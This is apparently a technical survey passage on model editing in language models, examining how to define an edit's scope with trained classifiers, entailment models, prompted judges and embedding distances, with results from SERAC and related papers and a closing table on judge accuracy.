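# Using language models and entailment classifiers to define which inputs a model edit covers

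## What region should an edit cover, and why let a model draw it?

Model editing changes a trained language model's output on some inputs while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. It is useful because the facts a model stores in its parameters during training can go out of date, and retraining takes money and computation and can damage abilities the model already had. An editor, the algorithm that makes the change, needs only one example of the new behaviour or one instruction. Some editors alter the parameters, while others leave them unchanged and add a component that catches certain inputs and supplies a different answer.

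The person making an edit writes down one input and expects many others to change with it, but this doesn't happen automatically. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) retrained only the first layer of a fact-checking model on single claims. The model's verdict flipped on every one of those claims, but on only 42% of their machine-generated rewordings. Whether this is a failure depends on which inputs should have changed.

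*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an editor called SERAC, illustrates the problem with the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". After this edit, the model should name Johnson however a user words the question. It should also correctly answer questions whose answers follow from the edit, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM". The edit should not change the model's answer to a question about which continent Mount Whillans is on.

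The edit is an illustration, not a current fact. Keir Starmer handed the office of prime minister to Andy Burnham on 20 July 2026 (*Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026), and Burnham answered the Liaison Committee's questions as prime minister on 30 November (*Oral evidence*, 2026). So the "correct" answer under an edit is the one that would be right if the edit were true.

Mitchell and colleagues define the true scope of an edit, S, as the set of inputs whose true label the edit affects. Membership depends on answers, not on wording or topic. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" belongs to S although its answer is a country rather than a person, while "Who was the UK PM in 1990?" is outside S although it shares most of its words with the edit. Membership also depends on what was true before the edit. When May was in office, the answer to the true-or-false question about her was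 "true", and the edit changes it to "false". If the same edit is made in late 2026, the answer is "false" before and after, so that question is no longer in S, but the same question about Burnham is.

Some inputs are not clearly inside or outside an edit's scope. The answer to "Who leads the Conservative Party?" perhaps ought to change, because a prime minister normally leads a party, but the edit doesn't specify this. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", and they train their editor on examples from inside and outside the scope instead of defining it explicitly.

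### Two demands on an edit, and what a test score leaves open

Write e for the edit, f for the original model, f′ for the edited one, and y(e, x) for the correct answer to input x once e holds. A good edit satisfies two demands:

- Inside: for every x in S, f′(x) = y(e, x).
- Outside: for every x not in S, f′(x) = f(x).

In 2021, De Cao and colleagues limited an edit's effects outside its region by requiring that a prediction change only if one of the revised facts influences the input. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, give a softer requirement that the model's probability distribution over outputs move by at most a small amount ε on every input the edit should leave alone. This version suits editors that alter the parameters, since even a small alteration will usually shift some probabilities a little.

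Both demands are statements about all inputs, so a single counterexample makes either of them false. Researchers normally measure rates on a sample of inputs instead. In the SERAC paper, edit success is the share of sampled in-scope inputs that the edited model answers correctly, and drawdown is the share of sampled out-of-scope inputs on which the edited and original models disagree. SERAC's drawdown on the standard question-answering test was 0.009. That is an excellent score, but it still refutes the outside demand, because the two models disagreed on roughly nine in a thousand of the sampled questions. Even a drawdown of exactly zero would not have proved the demand, because the models could still disagree on questions outside the sample.

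A score also depends on who chose the test inputs. When Mitchell and colleagues added entailed questions to the in-scope inputs and chose out-of-scope inputs that resembled the edit, edit success fell from 0.572 to 0.321 for ordinary fine-tuning and from 0.986 to 0.913 for SERAC. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a significant drop for every method it tested when the evaluation checks the edited fact with a true-or-false question, even where the usual success rate is very high. For inputs outside the edit's scope, *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that most edited models looked much like the originals on locality questions drawn from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, whereas questions written specifically to test locality showed clear differences between the methods.

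Even the wording of an unrelated question can affect whether an edit changes the model's output. Rizwan and colleagues edited models with AlphaEdit and then asked about facts that had nothing to do with the edit. The most probable next token changed on 57% of the prompts that shared the edit's wording and on 49% of the prompts that asked the same questions in other words. Both rates are bad, because an edit should leave unrelated outputs unchanged, but a tester who used only the reworded prompts would have reported less damage.

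Recent work mostly still follows this pattern. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), which set out to make evaluation more realistic, tests the inside of the region on paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and the outside on unrelated question-answer pairs. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also averages over given sets of paraphrases and unrelated prompts. These averages are useful for comparing editors, but claims about all inputs require a definition of the region, not only a sample from it.

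### Why a list or a distance ball will not do

The simplest region to write down is a list of paraphrases, which early editing work relied on. De Cao and colleagues translated each input into German with one model and back into English with another, which gave 25 candidate rewordings. They discarded every candidate on which the unedited model's prediction differed from its prediction on the original input, and used the rest for training and evaluation.

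Twenty-five rewordings cover only a small fraction of the ways an input can be phrased. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, observe that users can ask a chatbot whether it is human in a near-infinite number of ways, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?". De Cao's fact-checking model has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows more than 10⁴⁴ strings of ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but listing the meaningful ones is still impractical.

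The lists can also be wrong. On question answering, De Cao's editor carried its changes over to 86.5% of the machine-made rewordings and 92.1% of the human ones, and the authors suspect that some of the machine-made ones did not mean the same as the original. Their filter also adds a bias, because it removes the rewordings on which the unedited model was already inconsistent, and an edit may well be least likely to carry over to those. And a list of paraphrases, however long, leaves out entailed questions. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. The edit answers "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" by entailment, although the question is not a rewording of the edit.

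A distance ball lets an edit cover every input whose embedding (the vector a language model assigns to a text) lies within some radius of the edit's own. This covers inputs that nobody wrote down, and checking whether an input is inside the ball takes little compute. But closeness in vector space doesn't guarantee that texts share a meaning. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" often lies closer to the edit than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" does. When that happens, no radius works, because any ball large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the Portsmouth prompt.

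How often this happens depends on the model. The wrong prompt was closer in 46% of test cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7b and 10% for GPT2-XL. These prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of edits whose unrelated prompts are designed to resemble the edit, so the percentages apply to hard cases, not everyday questions. The three models are also old. Recent embedding models separate the CounterFact cases almost perfectly, according to the 2026 paper by Rizwan and colleagues, but they still perform poorly when two sentences share most of their words and differ only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in who did what to whom.

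Editors that rely on such balls can cover too little or too much. With a very small radius, GRACE on Llama-2-7b left 99.7% of CounterFact's unrelated prompts alone but applied the edit to only 0.2% of the paraphrases. On a different dataset with GPT2-XL, MELO reached every paraphrase but preserved the model's answer on only 0.4% of the unrelated prompts. Mitchell and colleagues tested a ball as a baseline, which returns the stored answer for any input near the edit. Its edit success fell from 0.944 to 0.515 on the harder questions, partly because a stored answer can be wrong for a question inside the ball. For example, "Boris Johnson" is the wrong answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" Drawdown rose from 0.051 to 0.132 because the harder out-of-scope questions resembled the edit and more of them fell inside the ball.

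*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* trains a small network to move paraphrases of an edit closer to it and push unrelated prompts away, and only then draws the ball. The share of cases in which an unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than a paraphrase dropped from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small and from 11% to zero for Llama-2-7b. The ball began to track meaning once the network had learned from labelled pairs which texts belong together. Such a model can also decide by itself which inputs an edit covers.

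### The judged region

A judge J is a model that takes an edit e and an input x and returns a score for whether the edit applies to x. Choose a threshold t. The judged region is then

R = {x : J(e, x) ≥ t},

that is, all inputs whose score reaches the threshold. In SERAC the judge is a small network called a scope classifier, which outputs an estimated probability, and t is 0.5. Other judges compare meaning, test for entailment or ask whether the input is on the edit's topic.

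Letting a model draw the region is useful because R then settles the status of every input, including those nobody has thought of. To check a new question against the edit about Johnson, one runs J and compares two numbers. A careful person might judge any single question better, but unlike J, a person cannot judge every query a deployed model receives or appear as a term in a mathematical statement. Once J's parameters and the threshold are fixed, "for every x in R" has a definite meaning, whereas "for every x in S" refers to a set that no one knows how to compute.

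Letting a model draw the region also builds on earlier practice. In 2021, translation models wrote the paraphrases, and the model under repair filtered them. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues made edit scope a named concept and picked their hard out-of-scope questions with an embedding model that scored similarity to the edit. Those models helped define the region implicitly and for a few samples, whereas an explicit judge does so openly for all inputs.

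The judge makes two kinds of mistakes. A miss is an input in S that the judge leaves out of R. In the years when "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM" belonged to S, it would be a miss if it scored 0.4 at a threshold of t = 0.5. A false accept is an input outside S that the judge includes in R, such as "Who was the UK PM in 1990?" if it scored 0.6. Raising t can only shrink R, so it never adds a false accept or removes a miss. Lowering t does the reverse. If the judge scores some input outside S higher than one inside S, no threshold can eliminate both errors. This is the same problem as in the Portsmouth example, with scores instead of distances.

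The user who asked about Theresa May would still get the old answer even if we declared the judge an oracle, a procedure whose verdict defines what is correct. R and S would then be the same by definition, so no errors would be counted.

### Three sets that are easy to confuse

Besides S and R, there is a third set, the inputs that a particular proof or sample actually covers. This set can be smaller than a reader supposes, whether "guarantee" means a proved statement about all inputs in a region or a statistical bound on how often failures occur over some distribution of inputs. *FORGE* (2026), for example, repairs language models that produce toxic text. It tries each candidate edit, measures the toxicity of the full output sentence, and undoes the edit if toxicity has risen by more than a set tolerance. Its guarantees are proved, but only for the samples used in the repair. They do not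 cover a reworded version of one of those samples, even if it belongs to the true scope and would satisfy any sensible judge.

We can draw S and R as two partly overlapping ovals, with S on the left, on a page where each point is a possible input. Ordinary rewordings of "Who is the UK PM?" lie in the overlap, where the judge is right to accept them. The misses lie in the part of S outside R, and the false accepts lie in the part of R outside S. The Mount Whillans input is far outside both ovals.

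We can add the inputs that the evidence covers to the same diagram. A test or repair set appears as scattered dots, some in the overlap and perhaps a few elsewhere, with gaps between them. A proof over a region of vectors appears as a patch, which may cover part of the overlap and extend into either crescent. Much of the vector region may match no point on the sheet because, as Casadio and colleagues note, usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region correspond to valid sentences.

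## What is the judge asked, and how does it answer?

A judge returns one number for an edit and an input. That number can measure whether the two texts mean the same thing, whether they share a topic, or whether the answer to the input follows from the edit. The edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" covers a different set of inputs under each of these relations.

| Input | Same meaning | Same topic | Consequence |
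|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" | no | yes | yes |
| "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM" | no | yes | yes |
| "Where did Boris Johnson go to university?" | no | yes | no |
| "Who was the UK PM in 1990?" | no | yes | no |
| "What continent is Everest on?" | no | no | no |

The same-meaning criterion is too narrow for this edit because it leaves out the two entailed questions. The same-topic criterion is too wide because a judge that accepts every question about Johnson would apply the edit to the one about his university. The edit doesn't help answer that question, since Johnson went to Oxford whether or not he holds office. Only the consequence criterion gives the right result in all six rows, provided, for the third row, that May was in office at the time of the edit.

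Consequence is also the hardest relation to test, because the edit rarely contains every premise. "May is not the UK PM" follows from "Johnson is the UK PM" only with the added premise that the UK has one prime minister at a time. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to make such premises explicit. They ran a rule-mining program over a knowledge graph (a database of subject-relation-object facts) and had a language model write test questions from the rules it found. One rule gives a person their spouse's nationality, so if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the benchmark requires her husband's nationality to change too.

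That rule has many exceptions, and a sensible editor might well leave the husband British. Some of the other mined rules have little to do with the questions they accompany. One, paired with a question about Carl Sagan's occupation, links two entries in the graph because they share a thumbnail picture. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues report a gap of up to 24% between editors' scores on directly edited facts and on entailed ones. Some of that gap may come from questions whose expected answer doesn't follow from the edit.

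For some edits, topic is the right relation. The edit "Topic: jazz, Sentiment: positive" is meant to make a chatbot speak well of jazz. It states no fact, so it has no consequences to trace, and "What do you think of jazz?" is in scope because it is about jazz. Mitchell and colleagues built a dataset of such edits from 15,989 topics. They made in-scope prompts by inserting the topic into templates such as "What do you think of …?" and counted prompts about any other topic as out of scope. SERAC reached an edit success of 0.991 with no drawdown, while the other editors that could take such instructions stayed near 0.5. The test is easy, though, because the templates name the topic, so a plain word search would find most of the in-scope prompts. The results don't establish whether a question about Miles Davis falls under the jazz edit.

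Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, use a topic relation without that shortcut. They look for models that take a fixed stance whenever a public figure or an ideology comes up. They define the region with an indicator that equals 1 if the prompt contains the concept, in whatever words, and 0 otherwise.

### Does an edit have one correct scope?

The true scope S presupposes that every input has one correct answer once the edit holds. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They argue that editing a model is a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a single theory of which old beliefs to give up.

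One example from Hase and colleagues is an edit stating that the UK prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. "Where does the prime minister live?" is clearly in scope because the old answer is now wrong, but the edit doesn't supply a new one. Several possible worlds fit the edit, and there is little reason to prefer one over another. The same problem arises with an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so the right answer to "What is Obama's nationality?" is unclear. Hase and colleagues expect this problem with many edits that deny a true fact without replacing it.

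Judging an edited model's conclusions is also difficult because two rational agents who start with different beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Whether the model has drawn the wrong conclusion therefore depends on its other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked them.

An edit can also change the probability of an answer without determining the answer. If we learn that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, we should change our estimate of the chance that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much. Experts may reasonably disagree, and human judgements of entailment sometimes split into two groups that a majority vote misrepresents. A judge trained on majority labels would return a confident yes or no even when the people who made the labels had no clear answer.

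Hase and colleagues respond by building a small artificial world in which the correct answers are known. They took people, places and relations from the public database Wikidata and chose how the facts depend on one another, for example that a place of birth makes a certain citizenship likely. They then trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. For any edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related statement should have afterwards. The edited language models' probabilities consistently diverged from these targets. The Bayesian model defines an edit's scope exactly, but as a matter of degree and only relative to the data and dependencies that the experimenters chose.

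Mitchell and colleagues let the training examples define an edit's scope, so scope is partly the developer's decision. Two developers could choose different scopes for the same edit without either being wrong.

The two positions are closer than they look. "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" each have the same answer in every possible world where Johnson is the UK PM, so both are in scope on any view. The answer to "Who is the UK deputy PM?" varies between those worlds, and Mitchell and colleagues place that question near the edge of the edit's scope. A new prime minister often picks a new deputy, and Moteu Ngoli and colleagues expect an edit that names a new US president to change the vice president as well. So some inputs are definitely in S, while others are undecided until the developer says what else to hold fixed. A judge with a threshold still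 returns yes or no for the undecided inputs, and its output doesn't show that they were undecided.

### Three judges that need no training on edits

#### An entailment classifier, run both ways

An entailment classifier takes two texts and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, depending on whether the first text makes the second true, leaves it open or makes it false. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned this idea into a procedure for comparing two answers to a question:

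1. Put the question in front of each answer. "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing, but "What is the capital of France? Paris" does.
2. Join the two texts with a separator and run them through DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on sentence pairs with entailment labels.
3. Swap the two texts and run the model again.
4. Return "equivalent" only if both runs gave the label "entailment".

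This version uses no numerical threshold because it takes the label the model ranks highest. *SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a score E(a, b) between 0 and 1 for how far a entails b, and counts a as entailing b when the score exceeds a threshold τ. For an edit e and an input x, the two-way test then amounts to a judge with J(e, x) = min{E(e, x), E(x, e)}, because both scores exceed τ exactly when the smaller one does.

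Running the entailment classifier once, from the edit to the input, tests whether the edit has consequences for the input. Both entailment and contradiction must then count as acceptance. The edit contradicts "Theresa May is the UK PM", for example, so it changes the answer to the true-or-false question about her. Only the neutral label means that the edit does not change the answer.

Users mostly send questions, however, and entailment holds between statements. A true-or-false question is easy to convert into a statement, but "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" needs its answer filled in first, and the system doesn't have that answer yet when it must decide whether the edit applies. The completed statement, "Boris Johnson is the PM of the UK", and the edit entail each other, so the two-way test accepts an input that it would reject as a bare question. The region therefore depends as much on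 what the developer feeds into the classifier as on the classifier itself.

The two-way test can also separate answers that differ only in how much detail they give. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one answer dates the launch of a television service to 1998 and another to 1 October 1998. The precise date entails the year but not the reverse, so the test treats the answers as different, although the person asking probably wouldn't care about the difference. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) has similar cases, including two correct descriptions of mammals that fail the test because one adds "like humans and dogs".

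#### A prompted language model

A general-purpose language model can do the same job from a written instruction. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model a question and two possible answers, asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second, and restricted the reply to "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A second call with the answers swapped completes the two-way test. They chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with human raters', and Min and colleagues later used GPT-4o-mini in the same role. Because the output is a word, the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold unless they use the probability the model assigns to that word.

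A developer can prompt a language model to judge any relation, whereas a ready-made entailment classifier is limited to its three labels. For example, the developer could replace the entailment question with "Would this edit change the correct answer to this question?", which is the definition of S in plain words. But the prompt's wording and the model's version then become part of the region's definition. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) ran one procedure with DeBERTa and again with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and treated the results as two variants of their measure. Regions defined by different judges should likewise be treated as variants, since changing the judge gives a different R even if the edit and the threshold stay the same.

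#### Embedding distance

The distance ball is the judge that takes the least compute. The lookup baseline that Mitchell and colleagues tested represents each text as a vector, the average of the base model's last hidden states. It accepts an input whose vector is within 2.75 of the edit's vector for question answering, or within 4 for fact-checking. These thresholds apply only to the models that produced the vectors, so a developer has to find new ones for every model.

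An embedding model processes each text once, separately, and the resulting vectors can then be compared with simple arithmetic, whereas an entailment classifier needs two passes for every pair. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* proposes replacing entailment with cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), partly to save this computation and partly because a graded score doesn't discard near-equivalents. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups answers by their embedding distances alone. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares a language model, an entailment classifier and embedding clusters with human groupings of the same answers, and none of the three is best on every measure.

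Distance does not test for a stated relation, so a developer who wants an edit to cover its consequences can only achieve this by training the distance measure on examples.

### SERAC's trained scope classifier

SERAC trains its judge directly on pairs of edits and inputs. It keeps the edits in a list and leaves the base model f untouched. The scope classifier g scores each edit–input pair, and a separate counterfactual model h answers questions as if a given edit were true. For a new input x, the system scores x against every stored edit, picks the edit e* with the highest score and calls that score β. Then:

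- if β < 0.5, the output is f(x), the base model's own answer;
- if β ≥ 0.5, the output is h(e*, x).

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the rule with three edits: Johnson is the UK PM, Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, and HCN is poisonous. "Is Messi at Barça?" matches the second edit, so h receives both that edit and the question. "Why is the sky blue?" matches none of them, so it goes to the base model, which answers exactly as it did before any edits.

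Because h receives only one edit, separate edits interfere with each other less. But if one edit moves Messi to a new club and another gives that club a new coach, answering "Who is Messi's coach?" requires both edits, and h gets only one. The rule also doesn't take an edit's age into account. If the list holds "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" and, from a later date, "Who is the UK PM? Andy Burnham", the rule selects whichever scores higher, so someone has to delete the old edit.

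#### Training the classifier

Each training step takes an edit e, an input x_in that the edit should affect and an input x_out that it should not. The loss is the average over the training set of

−[log g(e, x_in) + log(1 − g(e, x_out))].

An in-scope input that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one that scores 0.4 adds about 0.92. An out-of-scope input that scores 0.6 also adds about 0.92, so misses and false accepts of the same size increase the loss equally.

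The loss pairs every in-scope input with one out-of-scope input, so a perfectly trained classifier gives 0.5 to an input that is equally typical of both groups. In use, out-of-scope inputs far outnumber in-scope ones. If one query in a thousand concerns the edit, and queries otherwise resemble the training examples, a query that scores 0.5 has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in scope. The score would have to reach 0.999 for the chances to be even. The 0.5 cut-off is therefore a convention that suits balanced test sets, and a deployed system might need a much higher one.

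#### Where the training examples came from

The classifier learns what relation to look for between an edit and an input from these examples, so how they are built matters more than what the classifier is called. For the basic question-answering task, the in-scope inputs are rewordings of the edit and the out-of-scope inputs are random questions from the dataset. A classifier trained only on those could do well by learning to recognize inputs that mean roughly the same thing as the edit.

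The harder task adds questions about an edit's consequences, which Mitchell and colleagues generated with existing software. One program turned a question and its answer into new questions that follow from them. The results were usually understandable but not always grammatical. Another program turned the question and answer into a statement, to which they added "True or false:". For the false versions, they used a random wrong answer. For the edit "USS Lawrence was a Gearing-class destroyer", for example, one true-or-false question is whether it was a Paulding-class destroyer, and the answer is "false".

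The embedding search for hard out-of-scope questions finds examples such as the same question about USS Sumner, which shares nearly all its words with the edit. But the search measures only similarity. The procedure, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, doesn't check that the edit leaves the answer to the question it finds unchanged, so it could occasionally label a true paraphrase "out of scope". The in-scope consequences come from a couple of mechanical transformations, so good results on them don't show that the classifier would recognise a question about the prime minister's spouse as in scope.

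For fact-checking, the edits are sentences of evidence from Wikipedia revisions in the first half of 2020, and the inputs are claims. A claim that the evidence supports is in scope. The paper's printed definition also puts claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts in scope, and claims that it contradicts out of scope. This is backwards if scope means the inputs whose answer the edit affects. The two labels are probably swapped in print, because the evidence does not contradict the paper's example of a hard out-of-scope claim. In that example, the evidence is that fewer than half of the 16 American football teams in the AFC reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and the claim is the same except that the period ends in 2017.

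That claim follows from the evidence, since a shorter period cannot contain more teams. Training on its label therefore teaches the classifier to reject a valid consequence. We can't tell from one example how common such wrong labels are, but it shows how easily they arise when two texts differ by one number.

#### Two architectures

Mitchell and colleagues built the classifier in two ways. The first, Embed, computes one vector for the edit and one for the input, and scores the pair as g = exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the vectors. The score is at least 0.5 when d is at most √(ln 2), or about 0.83. Embed therefore uses a fixed radius around each edit, as the lookup baseline does, but its training has arranged the space so that one radius works reasonably well for all edits.

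The second classifier, Cross, runs the edit and the input through the network together, so every word of one can affect how the network represents every word of the other. This makes it easier to compare two texts that differ only in a count, such as 105,000 and 111,000 deaths, than if each text were first reduced to a single vector. The table gives results for whole editors with each classifier, built on a smaller network (distilBERT) or a larger one (BERT-base), with ten edits at a time.

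| Classifier | Hard questions: edit success | Hard questions: drawdown | Fact-checking: edit success | Fact-checking: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embed, distilBERT | 0.921 | 0.029 | 0.792 | 0.247 |
| Embed, BERT-base | 0.945 | 0.034 | 0.792 | 0.247 |
| Cross, distilBERT | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.831 | 0.074 |
| Cross, BERT-base | 0.983 | 0.007 | 0.855 | 0.096 |

The choice between Embed and Cross matters far more than the size of the network. On fact-checking, the Embed editor changed the model's verdict on about a quarter of the claims it should have left alone, while the Cross editor did so on less than a tenth. These figures include the counterfactual model's mistakes as well as the judge's, but the judge was less accurate on hard in-scope questions, at 85.5% compared with 98.7% for the counterfactual model.

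Cross is slower because it must run once per stored edit for each query, while Embed can compute the edits' vectors once and reuse them. With ten edits, a fact-check took 19 milliseconds with Cross, compared with 7 for the base model alone. A question took 92 milliseconds with Embed, compared with 87 for the base model alone. At a thousand edits the difference would be much larger. These results date from 2022, and both classifiers use networks that are small by today's standards, so the comparison is better evidence about the two designs than about how well a current judge could do.

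### Do the verdicts fit together?

Sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation. Every text means the same as itself (reflexivity). If A means the same as B, then B means the same as A (symmetry), and if B also means the same as C, then A means the same as C (transitivity). A relation defined by applying a threshold to scores need not have these properties.

It is easy to make a judge symmetric, so that swapping the two texts doesn't change its answer. The two-way entailment test is symmetric by construction, because swapping the texts only swaps its two runs. A judge that decides whether one text follows from another shouldn't be symmetric, since "Johnson is the UK PM" entails "The UK has a prime minister" but not the other way round.

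Transitivity is harder. Take three questions:

- A: "Who is the UK PM?"
- B: "Who leads the UK?"
- C: "Who is the UK's head of state?"

Suppose an embedding places A, B and C on a line at 0, 0.6 and 1.2. A and B are 0.6 apart, as are B and C, so SERAC's formula gives each pair a score of exp(−0.36), or about 0.70. A and C are 1.2 apart and score exp(−1.44), or about 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. The last verdict is correct, because C is about the monarch. The other two are defensible, because "leads" can mean governing a country or being its head of state.

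Better calibration would not remove the problem. Even if a judge's scores were the exact probabilities that two texts mean the same thing, it could give 0.9 to A and B, 0.9 to B and C, and only 0.8 to A and C, because either of the first two matches could be wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, it would accept the first two pairs and reject the third.

The judged region is still well defined, because one comparison with the edit determines whether an input belongs to it. But R depends on how the developer worded the edit. If the edit reads "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the region includes B and leaves out C. If it reads "Who leads the UK? Boris Johnson", the region also includes C, and the system may tell a user that Johnson is the head of state. If matching were a true equivalence relation, any two wordings that match each other would give the same region.

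Meaning can drift further if a developer chains paraphrases, collecting everything that matches the edit, then everything that matches those texts, and so on. Each link passes the test, but the final text may not match the edit. With the Embed classifier, two steps that each score 0.5, the minimum for acceptance, can lead to a text that scores only 1/16 against the original edit. After n such steps the score can fall to 2 to the power −n², which is 1/512 after three. An entailment classifier doesn't have even this limit, because its scores don't behave like distances. The remedy is to compare every new text with the original edit, not only with the paraphrase it came from.

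#### Clustering by two-way entailment

The same weakness affects the best-known use of the two-way test, which is measuring how uncertain a language model is about an answer. If a model answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time, its uncertainty looks high when we count the three strings separately. Kuhn and colleagues cluster answers with the same meaning, add up the probabilities in each cluster, and then compute the entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread. They call the result semantic entropy. Merging the two Paris answers lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect answers that a model has made up, because these tend to differ in meaning each time.

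The algorithm forms clusters by taking the answers one at a time. The first answer starts a cluster. The algorithm compares each later answer, in both directions, with the first member of every existing cluster. The answer joins a cluster if the classifier finds entailment in both directions, and starts its own if it matches none. Comparing only with the first member saves classifier runs, since comparing every pair among ten answers would take 90 runs, two for each of the 45 pairs. Kuhn et al. and Farquhar et al. both justify the shortcut on the grounds that equal meaning is transitive.

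When the judge isn't transitive, the result depends on the order of the answers. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, as before. If A comes first, B joins it, C doesn't match A, and the clusters are {A, B} and {C}. If C comes first, the clusters are {B, C} and {A}. If B comes first, both others match it and all three form one cluster. If the three texts are equally probable, the entropy is 0.64 in the first two cases, which makes the model look unsure, and zero in the third, which makes it look perfectly certain.

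Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their relation is not strictly transitive, that there is no unique set of clusters, and that the clusters might depend on the order of comparison. They didn't find this a noticeable problem in practice, because the clusters usually looked clear-cut on inspection. That is plausible for short factual answers, many of which are nearly identical or plainly different. It is weaker evidence for model editing, where the difficult inputs are the ones that nearly match. The procedure is still in use, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes it in essentially the same way.

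A stricter rule would require every member of a cluster to match every other, as Dai and colleagues' definition does. This rules out the single cluster {A, B, C}, but {A, B} with {C} and {A} with {B, C} both satisfy the rule, so it doesn't determine which grouping to use. Another approach uses no clusters. According to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kernel Language Entropy connects each pair of answers with a weight that counts how many directions of entailment hold, and computes the uncertainty from the whole graph. Texts can then be related without being equivalent, and their order no longer matters. This works for measuring uncertainty because the result is a number, but an editor has to either apply the edit to a query or not, so it needs a cut-off.

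SERAC's routing rule always uses the stored edit as the representative and compares each query with it alone, so its verdict doesn't depend on earlier queries. The verdict still depends on wording. A developer can reduce this dependence by storing the edit in several phrasings and accepting a query that matches any of them, which catches more of the true scope but adds the false accepts of every phrasing. Requiring a match with all of them instead reduces false accepts but misses more of the true scope.

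## How often are judges wrong about meaning?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that classifiers built to recognise equal meaning disagreed with people on about one pair of answers in five. They needed such a classifier to reward a language model for giving varied answers. Earlier researchers had asked people to judge pairs of model responses to 1,100 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a small network, ModernBERT-base, on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on the other 100. It matched the human label on 78% of them, and an older classifier built from the same annotations matched 79%. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, which received written instructions instead of training examples, did worse.

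With only 100 test pairs, the new classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 69% to 85%, so the one-point difference between the trained classifiers doesn't show that either is better. The pairs are also a language model's responses to open-ended requests, not edits and user queries. Two jokes about programming can count as equivalent because both play on the double meaning of "bug", though neither joke entails the other. The prompted models had only a paragraph of instructions, which asked whether the second response would give a reader substantially new information, while the trained classifiers had a thousand examples of where people drew that line. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompted models applying a different standard of equivalence rather than misreading the responses.

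Li and colleagues trained another classifier for solutions to maths problems, and it scored 89% on 200 examples. Llama-3.3-70B labelled those examples, so the score measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

### Accuracy depends on what the judge compares

Short factual answers are much easier to judge. Dai and colleagues tested their entailment classifier on answers that five question-answering systems gave to two sets of factual questions. People had already labelled whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. The table shows how often each method agreed with those labels, as a range across the five systems.

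| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 80.3–89.7% | 89.8–94.7% |
| Entailment classifier | 87.0–95.3% | 93.2–97.2% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6–94.5% | 96.5–97.8% |
| Human | 95.5–96.8% | 98.8–100% |

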